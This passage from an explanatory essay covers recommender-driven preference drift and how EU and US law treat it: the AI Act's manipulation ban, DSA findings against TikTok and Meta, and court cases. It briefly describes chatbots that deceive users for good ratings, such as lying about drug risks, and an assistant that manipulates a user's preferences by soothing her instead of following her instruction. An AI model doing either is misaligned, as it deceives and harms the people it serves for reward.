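Some technical fixes are less effective than they seem. Myopic recommenders still shifted simulated users' preferences, and context swapping failed on the simulated news site. Turning off X's algorithm may not undo its effects either, because people keep following the accounts it led them to. A better remedy would also list the accounts a user found through recommendations and offer to unfollow them.

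A better objective does not protect against an owner who edits it. Suppose a ranker predicts that readers will ask for more posts like the one they saw 6% of the time for polite posts and 3% of the time for hostile ones. Polite posts score 0.06 and hostile posts 0.03, so polite posts rank higher. If the owner then gives hostile posts a weight of 3, their score rises to 0.09 and they rank above polite ones.

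### Duties to study, report and act

Knowing tolerance needs a different remedy, because the company already has the evidence. Damages may not be enough, since a profitable company can treat them as a cost of doing business, and the New Mexico nuisance order did not require Meta to change its recommendation algorithm.

Punishing companies only for what they know also gives them a reason not to find out. The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the European Commission proposed in November 2026, has this problem in places. It would ban harmful personalized pricing when a trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that a customer is a child or vulnerable. But according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), traders wouldn't have to process any extra data to find out.

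A duty to study a system's effects stops a company from benefiting by not knowing them. A duty to report lets outsiders check the results, and a duty to act prevents the company from shelving a damning study and carrying on. Meta ended its Project Mercury research and never published it, which shows why all three duties matter. They are less effective against an owner who wants the effect, because that owner can design a study to miss it.

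### Objective or effect

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some forms of AI manipulation. During drafting, legislators moved the test from purpose towards effect. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques that a system used "in order to" distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a broader version, which Franklin and colleagues reproduce. It added purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and it covered systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour.

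The final text kept those changes. It applies when four conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

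The harm no longer has to be physical or psychological, but it has to be significant. It can build up over time, according to *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. That matters for drift, which may do little damage in any one week.

The word "purposefully" in the first condition makes the test less clear than "objective, or the effect" suggests. FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, and *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, warns businesses that some of the Act's bans apply whatever they intended or knew. But *EU AI Act unpacked 24*, by the law firm Freshfields, notes that under the Commission's guidelines, techniques are purposefully manipulative if they are designed to influence behaviour or "objectively aim" to do so. Incidental manipulation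 may therefore fall outside the ban.

The Act's ban probably wouldn't cover the click-trained feed. The feed shows real posts openly, so it is neither subliminal nor obviously deceptive. The ban also requires an effect on people's decisions, and three points of extra dislike don't amount to a decision. Franklin and colleagues wanted the Act to protect preferences as well as behaviour, which would have removed the need to show an effect on a decision. However, they proposed banning systems that "purposefully and materially" distort preferences, so their version might not have covered unintended drift either.

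Chatbots that learn to deceive people for good ratings fit Article 5 better. If one encourages a user's drug habit by lying about the risks, it uses a deceptive technique, and the harm is significant even if the developer wanted only good ratings. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* give a similar example. They apply something close to a negligence standard, under which the provider of a general-purpose chatbot is expected to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulation before release.

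A company might reply by citing another part of Recital 29, which cautions against assuming intent when the distortion comes from factors outside the provider's control. That could excuse a developer whose customer had secretly rewritten a chatbot's instructions, but it is a poor defense for a developer who chose to train on users' ratings, because that choice was within the developer's control.

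Breaking the ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission's guidelines recommend reading the ban narrowly. The guidelines are non-binding, as Radel-Cormann (2025) points out in *Prohibited AI practices*. The bans took effect in February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most of the member states the Commission consulted saw no need to amend the list of bans, partly because they had no experience of using it.

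### Systemic risk in Europe

The Digital Services Act avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on intent. Under Articles 34 and 35, very large platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services and reduce them. A company can break this rule by failing to look for a harm or failing to deal with it, whether or not anyone intended it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described platforms as "responsible for the effects they can have on their users" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

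The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026 that bear on addictive design or ranking:

- In February, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommender.
- In July, it made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram, which Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) covered.
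- On 6 November, it challenged the way TikTok's "For You" feed keeps recommending more of whatever a user interacts with.

Companies can contest preliminary findings before the Commission decides whether to fine them up to 6% of their annual turnover. TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

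The November case is the closest any regulator has come to addressing unintended preference drift directly. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials believed it was the first enforcement action in the world against a major platform's engagement-based ranking. They chose to examine videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as ones about sadness or dieting, because the alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds of them. With help from psychologists and psychiatrists, they analysed about 20,000 videos and internal documents. One official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. That makes sense because the case is about effects, but not having the algorithm would be a serious gap in a case about a secret edit.

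TikTok may also have knowingly tolerated some of the problems. It had identified them in its own risk assessments, but the Commission thinks it neither analysed them properly nor set adequate safeguards. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want rather than on signals such as how long they watch.

Under two proposed EU laws, a design's likely effects would also matter. The KIDS Act would bar platforms from using designs "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive use by children, according to Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026). Martin adds that the act would stop platforms from recommending content to children based only on engagement signals. The Digital Fairness Act would ban interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers".

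The Digital Fairness Act would also treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). A design that manipulates people into scrolling for another hour could therefore break consumer law even if they buy nothing. A law about economic behaviour would still be hard to apply to a shift in their political views. Both proposals still need approval from the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

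### The American paradox

In the United States, free speech law may protect deliberate steering better than drift. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. In a footnote, she said the opinion did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online".

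An owner who promotes hostile posts to make a political point is probably exercising editorial judgment, which the First Amendment protects. That protection might not cover a ranking algorithm that only predicts clicks. So the more clearly someone meant to influence readers, the harder it could be for the government to stop them. The reason is that a government that could punish a platform's political slant could also punish a newspaper's.

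In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied the same idea against a platform. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after TikTok's feed recommended a video of a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok invoked Section 230's protection for content posted by users. The court reasoned that if curation is a platform's own expression, as *Moody* suggested, then the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, and Section 230 didn't protect it.

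| If a court treats the ranking as | Government rules on ranking | Lawsuits over harm |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own expression | Hard to defend under the First Amendment | Section 230 may not apply, but the First Amendment might |
| An automatic response to users | Easier to defend | Section 230 is more likely to apply |

The court's reasoning is open to question, because TikTok's feed depends heavily on what each user does, and *Moody* left open how to treat that kind of feed. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another federal appeals court held that Section 230 did protect Facebook's ranking.

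The distinction would also be hard to apply because few feeds respond solely to users. Nearly every large platform mixes predicted engagement with rules about what it will promote. If courts protected only editorial feeds, a company could add a few content rules to its click ranker and claim that the whole feed was expression.

### Trials of other ways to rank

Researchers have tested several alternatives to engagement ranking on real people. The trials differed in method and length, so their results are only roughly comparable.

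| Change | Effect on people | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile political posts moved down on X | 2.1 points warmer towards the other party | Little or no fall |
| Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram | No significant change in political attitudes | Much less time spent |
| Random posts on an Indian video platform | No measurable change in political attitudes | 35% less time |
| Toxic posts hidden on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks | They posted less toxic content themselves | Less time spent and fewer adverts seen |

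The last row comes from *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues. Abandoning personalization drives people away without clearly changing their views, so removing one harmful element seems more promising. But companies have reason to resist even narrow changes if people would see fewer adverts as a result.

Ranking by considered preference means asking people what they want on reflection instead of inferring it from their clicks. KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, recommends that platforms optimize for "long-term user value", which it defines by people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by stated preference, the selection became less angry, but no one spent months using the new feed, so the study can't show whether people would keep wanting the same things.

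### Who decides which preferences are good?

Anyone who wants to correct drift has to decide which changes in people are bad. If engineers retrain the feed trained on clicks so that readers' dislike of the other party rises by two points instead of five, they have decided that readers should be less hostile. Because this changes millions of feeds and most readers never notice, a critic could fairly call it deliberate steering, though toward a more benign goal.

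One remedy is to give users a choice. Stanciuc (2026, *Digital Fairness Act*) reports that the proposed act would let people turn off addictive features. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that such remedies leave too much of the work to users (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*).

Evidence on existing controls supports her objection. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation recruited 22,722 YouTube users and randomly varied what happened when they rejected a video. Telling YouTube not to recommend the channel prevented 43% of similar unwanted recommendations, while clicking "Not interested" prevented only 11%. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics because that could create echo chambers, which is itself a judgment about what is good for users. According to the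 Society for Computers and Law's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission found that TikTok's "not interested" button stops working after a while and that its time limits are too easy to dismiss.

Giving users better controls can work. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, let a group of Americans set daily limits on their own phone apps. Those offered the limits used the targeted apps, mostly social media, for 22 minutes (16%) less a day. Participants decided for themselves how much use was too much. But such limits suit habits that people already regret, and someone whose feed has made them despise the other party may see nothing to fix.

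Under the stricter standard of reflective endorsement, a change is acceptable if the person would approve of it after thinking it over. Carroll and colleagues show the problem with this standard through an example in which Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it nags her. She ends up eating badly without guilt and approves of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified at the start. Her approval can't justify the influence that produced it. Requiring approval beforehand as well would be safer, but would rule out some changes people come to value.

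Neutral baselines are meant to let engineers avoid judging preferences and only try to keep them close to what they would have been without the system. But somebody has to choose the baseline, and a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, while a random one favours whatever is most plentiful. Carroll and colleagues present their baselines as a cautious way to flag changes for investigation, and accept that some of the flagged changes will be harmless. This more modest use is easier to defend, because a large gap between the new feed and two reasonable baselines is a reason to look more closely, whatever one thinks of the result.

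Someone must decide how an AI system should behave, and public deliberation gives that decision to a wider group. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained on the results showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and was about as capable. However, Anthropic still ran the process and turned the votes into training rules, and a majority can be wrong about what is good for a minority.

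None of these replies produces a neutral feed, but ranking by clicks isn't neutral either, because someone chose clicks as the measure. The objection also omits the difference between steering and manipulation. If a company announces that it will show fewer hostile posts, explains why, publishes the measured effect and lets people opt out, it is influencing readers openly, which isn't manipulation by Susser and colleagues' definition.

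Even with openness, a later owner could still use the same controls for something else. A model that can find hostile posts and move them down can also move them up, as Piccardi and colleagues did in their parallel experiment. A platform that adopts such a model to reduce drift therefore needs the change logs and editing limits that protect against steering. It also helps to start with harms that the people affected already complain about, such as lost sleep, before trying to correct their politics.
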